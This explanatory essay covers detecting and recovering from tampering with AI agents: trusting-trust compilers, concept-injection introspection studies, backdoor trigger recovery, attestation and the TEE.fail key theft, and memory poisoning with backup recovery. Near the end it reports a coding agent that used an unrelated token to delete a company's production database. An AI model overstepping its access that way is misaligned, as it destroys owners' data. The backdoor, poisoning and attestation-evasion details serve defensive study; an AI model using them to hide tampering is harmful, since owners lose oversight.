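If an owner asks an agent whether anyone has altered it, the alteration itself may affect the answer. Computer security has an older version of this problem, because an intruder who controls a machine can also change the programs its owner would use to look for intruders. Enterprise Networking Planet's *Tripwire* describes how an intruder typically gets in through an existing weakness and then installs a rootkit, a set of altered system programs that hides the break-in. On a Unix machine, altered copies of ls, which lists files, and ps, which lists running programs, can leave out the intruder's files and programs, so the lists look normal to the owner.

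### Keeping the baseline out of reach

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire in November 1992. It detects altered files by comparing their fingerprints (hashes) with a stored baseline. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) recommends keeping the baseline on read-only media, because otherwise an intruder could alter a program and replace its fingerprint in the baseline with the new one.

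The checker also has to work without the machine's own tools, because an intruder could replace the system's file-comparison program with one that never reports a difference. It also has to be hard to alter a file without changing its fingerprint. On a workstation of the time, finding a change to the login program that preserved its 16-bit checksum took 0.42 seconds. With a 128-bit function, 130 workstations computed 17 million fingerprints over several weeks without matching any of 10,000 stored ones.

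A rootkit in the core of the operating system can still defeat such a checker by supplying the original file whenever the checker tries to read the altered one. The owner can avoid this by starting the machine from a clean disk and examining the files from there.

The same precautions apply to AGENTS.md. If its saved hash is on the same disk, an agent with a file-writing tool can change both the file and the hash. Tampering would be much harder to hide from a second machine that holds the hash and reads the disk directly.

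### Thompson's compiler

An owner could try to remove altered programs by rebuilding everything from source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A compiler translates source code into a binary, which the computer runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that a malicious compiler can survive this rebuilding. He built the attack in three stages.

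1. He showed that a program can print its own complete source code, along with any extra material it carries.
2. He showed that a compiler can retain knowledge that is no longer in its source. Suppose programmers want it to recognize a new symbol, \v, for character number 11. They write the number 11 into the source and compile it. The new compiler recognizes \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every later version inherits the number from the binary that compiled it.
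3. He made the compiler recognize the source code of the Unix login program and add a second password that he knew. He also made it recognize its own source code and insert both changes again.

Thompson then compiled this source once, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source. A reader of the compiler's source would find nothing wrong, but each recompilation would produce another malicious compiler. He noted that an attacker could use other programs that process programs, or even a processor's microcode, and that attacks at lower levels would be harder to detect.

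Accounts of Thompson's trial of the attack differ. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson successfully used it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself and rebuilt it from assembly code, which unintentionally ended the attack. In both accounts, nobody found the attack by reading the source code.

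### Wheeler's second compiler

In 1998, Henry Spencer proposed a test that uses a second compiler to check the first, and David A. Wheeler's paper develops it. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source and T a different compiler. Let c(s, X) be the binary from compiling s with X.

| Step | If A is clean | If A contains Thompson's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compile s with A | The result is identical to A | The result is identical to A, because the attack reinserts itself |
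| Compile s with T, giving B = c(s, T) | B is a working compiler | B is a working compiler without the attack |
| Compile s with B, giving c(s, B) | The result is identical to A | The result differs from A |

A and B usually contain different bytes because different compilers produced them. But if A is clean, both do what s specifies, so they should compile the same source into identical binaries. The first row is a control that confirms A can reproduce itself, but it cannot reveal the attack.

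The compiler T can contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to put a matching attack in both compilers. The owner can make this harder by choosing a T with a different origin. A match shows only that the source corresponds to the binary, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious code.

This test has no direct equivalent for a language model. The training data and program correspond roughly to source code, and the weights to the compiled binary. But retraining with the same data and program gives slightly different weights even without tampering, so an exact comparison would fail for clean models too.

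### What an altered agent can know

Suppose Nadia's AGENTS.md file instructs her agent to send a copy of each invoice to her bookkeeper, and an attacker changes the bookkeeper's address. When Nadia asks whether anyone has altered the agent, the harness gives the model the current file as its standing instructions but no earlier version, so the attacker's address appears to be part of Nadia's own instructions. The model can accurately report where it sends invoices without detecting that the address has changed. In the AgentWorm tests, the hostile text also survived every restart, so a new session would not have helped.

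A model can sometimes recognize planted text as suspicious, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the rule about recommending a credit card. This recognition depends on the content of the text, and an ordinary address may contain nothing suspicious. If Nadia's agent runs a hash check instead, the evidence comes from the check, not the model.

Altered weights also make a model's self-report less reliable, because the model uses those weights to produce its answer. PoisonGPT, for example, had only its edited weights from which to generate an answer about the moon landing. Experiments can test whether a model can detect any change to its own processing.

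### Concepts inserted while a model runs

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could notice changes to their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a technique called concept injection. For a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. If v is the resulting vector, h the model's activations in a later conversation and α the strength of the injection, the altered activations are

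h′ = h + αv

Researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and identified the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate was probably below 3%.

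Positive answers were therefore far more informative than negative ones. Suppose one session in 100 involves an injection, and the model detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm. Any report of an injection would be correct, but a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 1% to about 0.8%.

Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the result wasn't just a general tendency to agree. However, the model often denied an injection that was clearly affecting its answer. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then described a calm ocean. Stronger injections could leave it too confused to answer.

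The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. An owner's question about tampering is closer to this version. Random vectors, which do not correspond to a known concept, were also harder to detect. Even at a much greater strength, the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

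*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of wording in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. Giving it a document which argued that AI introspection is possible raised the share of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Reading the internal signs might therefore reveal more than asking the model. Because wording can change what the model reports, an attacker who controls its instructions may be able to make it report fewer injections.

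In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Neither raised a false alarm in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. At some layers, though, the positive answers may have come from a bias toward answering yes to the prompt. An alarm would be useful even if the model misidentified the concept, because the owner could investigate by other means.

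Detection also depends heavily on which concept is injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and divided them at a detection rate of 32%, with 242 at or above that rate and 258 below it. An attacker who could test injections in advance might choose a concept that the model rarely notices.

These experiments are relevant to attacks in which someone controls the software that runs the model and changes its activations directly. They do not show that a model can notice a new line in AGENTS.md, which it receives as ordinary text, or a change to its weights, which the researchers left unaltered.

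Lindsey also tested tampering that more closely resembles altering an agent's saved conversation. He put an unrelated word in the model's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's activations at an earlier point in the conversation, the model often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. A model may therefore detect changes to its previous answers, but an attacker with access to its activations can interfere with this check too.

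### Behavior trained into the weights

Testing whether a model can report changes to its weights requires different experiments. Researchers have found that a model trained to make risky choices could describe itself as risk-seeking. Reporting a backdoor's trigger is harder, because training teaches the model to produce the behavior when the trigger appears, but not to identify the trigger from the behavior.

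Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion weights and asked the models to name the triggers. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger, and the best of five guesses averaged close to zero. Training the models on reversed examples, with the response before the request, barely helped.

They then trained the models to search for their own triggers:

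1. The model receives a request that would set off the backdoor if the trigger were present, and guesses the trigger.
2. A program adds the guess to ten similar requests and gives them to a fixed copy of the poisoned model.
3. A judge counts how many of the responses show the backdoor's behavior.
4. Training makes high-scoring guesses more likely.

The score for each guess is

reward = (E + E × L) / 2

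where E is the share of the ten attempts that worked and L favors short triggers. L is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each additional token, up to 20. A three-token trigger that works every time has L = 0.95 and scores (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975. That is the reward the model received in one example when it guessed the exact trigger, SUDO, which made it comply with harmful requests.

After this training, overlap with the real triggers ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, of which the model recovered five, enough to activate the backdoor. Shen and colleagues then used the recovered triggers to retrain the models, which reduced the SUDO backdoor's success rate from 79% to 5%.

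The defender in these experiments knew what harm the backdoor might do and could recognize it. Shen and colleagues also used the poisoned training data to create the reversed examples, and a person who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data. The method is closer to a search that uses the model to generate candidates than to an accurate self-report from an altered model. It is still useful to a developer who suspects the training data is poisoned.

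### Adapters that make models describe themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to reveal trained behavior without retraining each suspect model. They trained a known behavior into each of hundreds of copies of one base model. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make every copy describe its behavior. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new version of the base model and ask what it has learned.

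| Test | Result with the adapter |
|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a behavior | An auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool |
| Nine models secretly trained to answer encrypted harmful requests | One of five guesses was correct 57.8% of the time |
| Two models trained to conceal abilities | 33.0% of answers reported concealed ability, compared with 15.8% for other models |

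In the first test, the agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success. The adapter revealed that the models with encrypted requests had stopped refusing harmful requests, but not that they used a code. The third result gives only a weak warning, because almost one answer in six reported concealed ability in a model without it.

The adapter worked less well on behavior that was in the base model before the adapter's training. It described two such behaviors 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviors later. The method is therefore better suited to finding changes made during later training than a backdoor in the original model.

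In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found the adapter unreliable. They asked each of eight Qwen models 100 questions, sampled five answers per question, and counted a question as a success if at least one answer described the target behavior. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English answers, but on none for a model that switched entirely to French. For the second model, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described a behavior the model did not have.

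Kutsyk and Zieliński proposed a rival method that trains a separate adapter for each suspect model, using the data from that model's later training. Its average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the original adapter, and the share of answers that described invented behavior fell from 59% to 29%. Only someone with that data, such as the model's developer, could use this method. In one set of tests, successful reports stayed rare until the model had learned the hidden behavior and then became common, which suggests that the adapter did not simply repeat its training data.

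These success rates can overstate how useful the reports would be in practice, because the researchers knew which of the five answers was correct, while an owner would have to test each one. A specific report at least makes testing possible. If a model reports that it switches to French after a certain word, the owner can enter that word and check whether it does.

An attacker may also be able to train a model to give false reports about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that very small adapters were enough to make models describe their trained behavior, and warned that attackers could manipulate this ability. A model's failure to report a backdoor is especially weak evidence that it is safe, because some backdoors may be undetectable even by outside inspection.

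### Measured boot and attestation

Attestation takes the report away from the software under suspicion. It is a feature of trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that run programs and encrypt their data in memory. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs promise to keep data private and intact on remote servers that the user does not control. Combined with measured boot, which hashes each program before it starts, attestation can work as follows:

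1. When the protected system starts, trusted code in the hardware hashes the first program and records the hash in a protected register.
2. That program hashes the next one before starting it, and the chain continues through the operating system and possibly the agent's harness.
3. The owner's computer sends a new random number, so that an attacker cannot answer with an old report.
4. The hardware signs the register's value and the random number with a secret attestation key that ordinary software cannot read.
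5. The owner's computer checks the signature and compares the register with the value expected from clean software. If both are correct, it can send the agent its passwords or data.

Software can add to the register but cannot reset it. If r is the register's current value, m the hash of the next program and H a secure hash function, then

r′ = H(r, m)

where r′ is the new value. An altered program cannot remove itself from the record, because the program before it measured it before it ran. It could falsify the measurements that follow, but it has no practical way to find a false value that restores the expected result.

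The scheme relies on the hardware and its key instead of the operating system. An attacker who learns the key can sign a report that describes clean software on a machine running something else.

### TEE.fail

Researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted such keys in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record the data passing between them. The data is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An attacker can work out a secret key by watching for these repeats while the processor uses it.

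The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from both Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel or AMD still classed as trusted. The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, so an attacker could run AI programs without the protection described in the attestation report.

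A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged report that passed Intel's signature check at the highest trust level even though its software measurements were nonsensical. A careful owner would have rejected those measurements, but someone with the signing key could just as easily have signed the expected ones.

According to the post, Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection. AMD plans no firmware update, and a microcode update cannot fix Intel's memory encryption. Customers who use TEEs because they do not trust the server's operator are therefore left exposed to these attacks, since the operator's staff can physically access the memory.

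The attack requires physical access, so someone who only sends an agent a hostile email cannot carry it out. But a stolen key works anywhere until the manufacturer revokes it or the owner stops accepting it. An owner is better protected by accepting reports only from known machines in a guarded building than by accepting any report with a valid signature.

### What attestation leaves unmeasured

Even a genuine report covers only what the system measured, and usually describes the software at the time it loaded.

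| Change | Would an attestation report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altered operating system | Yes, if it is part of the measured startup |
| Altered weights file | Only if the system measures the weights before loading them |
| Bit flipped in GPU memory after loading | No |
| Hostile line in AGENTS.md | Only if the harness measures the file at each session |
| Backdoor in the developer's original weights | No, because the weights match the expected hash |
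| False note in MEMORY.md | Not reliably, because the file has no fixed correct hash |

The owner can extend the measurements to weights and configuration files, because these have an expected value, but memory files have none. Kim and Spafford had the same difficulty with ordinary files, and warned that reporting every expected change could hide the important ones.

Attestation could instead show that an approved program controls every write to memory and signs each entry. This would expose a note that an intruder added directly to the disk, but not a note that the assistant saved itself, as Ruth's did with the false bank account.

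## Restoring an infected agent from backup

An owner who finds a hostile line in an agent's files can delete it, but the agent may have been acting on it for weeks. Restoring a snapshot from before the infection removes the line and its effects on the agent's files, but also removes all the legitimate work done since. This works only if a clean snapshot still exists.

An invented example shows why restoring an infected agent can be difficult. Omar runs a small lettings agency. On day 1, his AI agent starts answering tenants' mail and keeping notes on repairs. A backup program copies the agent's files every midnight and keeps each copy for 30 days. On day 3, the agent reads a PDF that falsely claims Carrow Plumbing is the agency's approved firm for urgent repairs, and it saves the claim as a fact. The attacker owns Carrow and uses it to overcharge landlords.

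### Retention and dwell time

Dwell time is the time between an infection and its discovery. If a landlord questions a bill on day 20, Omar has the copies from nights 1 to 19, and the first two are clean. If nobody notices until day 40, he has the copies from nights 10 to 39, and all contain the false note.

Let i be the day of infection, f the day of discovery and R the number of days the program keeps each copy. The newest clean copy is from night i − 1. On day f, the program has already deleted everything from before night f − R. The clean copy therefore survives only if

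i − 1 ≥ f − R

The dwell time D is f − i, so this is the same as

R ≥ D + 1

Retention has to exceed dwell time. In Omar's case, the last safe day for the discovery is day 32.

| Day of discovery | Dwell time | Copies available | Clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 days | Nights 1–19 | 2 |
| 32 | 29 days | Nights 2–31 | 1 |
| 33 | 30 days | Nights 3–32 | 0 |
| 40 | 37 days | Nights 10–39 | 0 |

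If backups run every s days, the newest clean backup may be up to s days older than the infection, so R must be at least D + s.

Omar can't know the dwell time in advance. A planted note that takes effect only when a monthly report is due may do nothing visible for 31 days, and his backups go back only 30. But agents' notes are small, so he could keep copies for longer. If his agent's text files take up 5 MB, a year of daily copies needs less than 2 GB. The Git repository that OpenClaw recommends also keeps old versions of the workspace, without the 30-day limit. For larger stores, an owner could keep 30 daily copies and 12 monthly ones. Restoring after an old infection could then lose up to an extra month of work, but the owner would still have a clean copy to start from.

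### Finding the date of infection

On day 20, Omar knows that the note is false but not when it arrived. He knows what text to look for, so he can halve the range of possible dates with each check. The copies from nights 10 and 5 mention Carrow, the one from night 2 does not, and the one from night 3 does. These four checks date the infection to day 3, which is as precise as daily copies allow. That day's transcript shows which documents the agent read.

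Omar has to search every store, however. The agent first put the false claim in its daily notes, and a scheduled job moved it into MEMORY.md on day 6. If Omar searched only MEMORY.md, he would restore the copy from night 5, which still has the claim in the daily notes. The job could then move it into MEMORY.md again.

An owner who doesn't know what to look for can compare each copy with the next and read the differences. This is easy for AGENTS.md, which may have changed once in 19 nights, but tedious for a memory file that changes every night. Summary statistics are a poor substitute for reading. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) compares clean and attacked versions of the same memory by their growth and word overlap (the share of all distinct words that appear in both). It used a known clean version and known attack entries, so it did not test whether such measures can date an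 infection. If an attacker replaces one word, such as the plumber's name, in a note of 20 different words, the overlap is still 19/21, or 90%.

### The order of recovery

Omar's recovery has six steps:

1. He stops the agent and its scheduled jobs. He also stops the backup program from deleting old copies, because the last clean one would otherwise expire in 12 days.
2. He preserves the evidence by copying the disk, transcripts and tool logs to storage that the agent cannot write to.
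3. From another machine, he revokes every password, token and key that the agent could read.
4. He reinstalls the harness and add-ons from signed releases and restores the configuration from a version he has reviewed.
5. He chooses the copy from night 2, the newest one with no trace of the claim in any store.
6. He replays the legitimate work from day 3 onward.

If the infection includes malware, the first three steps need more care. The Tensorlake malware and SANDWORM_MODE could both erase files when a defender intervened, so revoking tokens or unplugging the network cable first could trigger the erasure. An owner can avoid this by first freezing the whole machine, either by pausing a virtual machine or by cutting the power to a physical one, which loses whatever was only in its working memory.

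The second step depends on logs that the agent could not change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving agents no write access to logs. In one of its examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

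Signed releases do not guarantee a clean rebuild either, since the infected AsyncAPI packages had valid provenance records. Omar should check for published warnings about each version before installing it.

### How replay can bring the infection back

The restored agent has no record of the last 17 days. The quickest way to catch up would be to let it reread all the mail, but that mail includes the PDF with the false claim. The same model with the same rules for saving notes would probably save the claim again.

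Removing the PDF may not be enough, because on day 10 the infected agent sent tenants a contact sheet that listed Carrow, and some of their replies quote it. During the replay, the agent would receive the claim from real tenants even if its own memory had been wiped.

Omar can reduce the risk by starting with records that the agent did not write. An ordinary program can load payments from the bank and appointments from the calendar without a model reading any free text. Omar can then turn off the agent's ability to send mail and make payments, and have it work through the remaining mail in small batches. After each batch, he checks the new notes for any claim about repairs that also appears in the infected copy.

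### Records derived from the poisoned one

Omar could instead copy the later notes from the infected agent into the restored one. This is faster, but many of those notes may depend on the false one. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an agent's memory after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of the session and U is whatever the memory system does to update itself, such as extracting facts or merging notes. The agent also consults Mₜ₋₁ during the session, so earlier memory influences τₜ as well. A hostile passage in session 3 can therefore affect every later version of the memory. Deleting the passage from M₁₉ does not produce the memory that the agent would have had without it.

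By day 20, Omar's agent has created several items from the PDF.

| Item | Created | Would a search for "Carrow" find it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily note | Day 3 | Yes | Delete it |
| The note's embedding in the search index | Day 3 | No, it is a list of numbers | Rebuild the index from cleaned notes |
| Line in MEMORY.md | Day 6 | Yes | Delete it |
| Contact sheet for tenants | Day 10 | Yes | Correct it and tell the tenants |
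| Summary stating that urgent plumbing jobs need no second quote | Day 14 | No | Delete it and restore the earlier policy |

The summary is the hardest to find, because it contains neither the plumber's name nor any wording from the PDF. A lineage record would connect it to the daily note. Without one, Omar has to suspect everything the agent wrote about repairs after day 3.

Ordinary use will not reliably clear false memories from an agent. Wang and colleagues planted false memories and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, while the memory system summarized, updated or discarded notes. The attack's success rate stayed high. Summarizing lowered the assistant's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81, a more noticeable effect than it had on the attack.

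Correcting the agent in conversation also leaves the record in place. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an agent with a stored preference for a risky email tool. The user explicitly corrects the agent, but a later task retrieves the preference and the agent goes back to the tool.

### Repair without a clean copy

If Omar discovers the infection on day 40, he can start with an empty memory and rebuild it from trusted records, or try to clean the infected one. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents clean their own memories. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with four memory systems and three models, using 310 cases in which the agent came across hostile material during an ordinary task. Once the material was in memory, they gave the agent a neutral request that did not identify the false entry.

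The agents removed or neutralized the false material in 86.3% of the poisoned cases and kept all the required genuine memories in 62.5%, but they did both in only 56.1%. In another 30.2%, they removed or neutralized the false material but lost some of the required genuine memories, so a test that checked only for removal would make the repairs look much better than they were.

The share of fully successful repairs varied widely. The table averages the results for the three models.

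| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own memory | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0 with a graph of linked names and topics | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM, which stores linked notes with keywords | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM had the best results on OpenClaw and the worst on Hermes, so an owner can't choose a memory system for easy repair without considering the harness. Small differences may mean little, because the researchers ran each case once per setup and used a language model as the judge, which agreed with two human reviewers about 91% of the time.

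*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes DREAM, a method that gradually weakens suspicious memories and strengthens harmless ones as the agent uses them. The paper reports that DREAM balances security and usefulness well and needs little computing power. Gradual weakening could spare genuine memories that look suspicious, but an owner who has already identified a false memory has little reason to weaken it slowly instead of deleting it.

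Chen and colleagues had the agents edit their memories and did not test restoring a snapshot. There seems to be no published measurement of rolling back an agent's memory and replaying later work, so it is unclear which method preserves more genuine information. Omar's copy from night 2 certainly lacks the false claim, but restoring it loses 17 days of notes that a successful repair would have kept.

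### Copies that the agent cannot change

Backups are useless if the infected agent can alter them. An agent with write access to the backup folder could delete the clean copies, either on a hostile instruction or by mistake. Even without permission to delete anything, an agent that can start backups could cause the same loss if the backup program keeps only the latest 30 copies, regardless of age. Running 30 backups in one hour would replace every clean copy.

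An offline copy is on a drive that the owner disconnects after each backup, so no software on the agent's machine can reach it. Write-once storage stays connected but blocks attempts to change or delete a copy until a set date. Neither works if the agent has a password that can override the protection. Omar could also have a second machine fetch the files using its own account, so that the agent has no access to the backups. With any of these arrangements, the backup program can still copy an infected file, and a write-once copy of the false note cannot be deleted until its set date. Omar should label such copies so that nobody restores one later.

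In April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database), a malfunctioning agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a single command that deleted the live data in nine seconds.

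Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too. But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy it used.

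Before that, PocketOS had restored its database from a three-month-old copy. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from independent records (payment histories, calendars and email confirmations), but gaps remained. Newer customers were still in the payment system but missing from the restored database, and he expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

Railway has since changed the command so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours. The retention rule applies here too. Two days is enough for a missing database, which Crane reported within ten minutes of discovering it, but it would not help with a false note that nobody notices for weeks.

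### What official guidance asks

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA and other US agencies published in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is mainly about preventing and detecting changes to data. It recommends hashes for stored data, a digital signature from whoever makes each revision, and a signed record of changes that permits additions but no deletions. Such a record would help Omar trace the false claim, provided the agent's harness logs each note and its source.

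None of the guide's ten general practices covers backups or restoring data. For broader advice, the guide refers readers to a catalog of security controls that includes backups, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also published guides on data integrity in 2020, including one on recovering from ransomware, but they predate agents like Omar's.

The guide also suggests that abrupt changes in a model's inputs or performance are more likely to come from an attack, and gradual ones from natural drift. This distinction may work for large-scale poisoning of training data, but it would not single out one new line in a memory file that grows every night.

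Guidance from 2026 covers recovery more fully. The joint guide on agents recommends keeping versions of an agent, so that operators can return it to known good behavior, and testing the procedures for recovering from a compromise. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises large organizations to practice restoring from backups that are recent, tested and protected against unauthorized access, changes and deletion. A company needs recent copies after a sudden loss like the one at PocketOS. But Omar also needs old copies, because on day 20 his 17 most recent copies all contain the false note.
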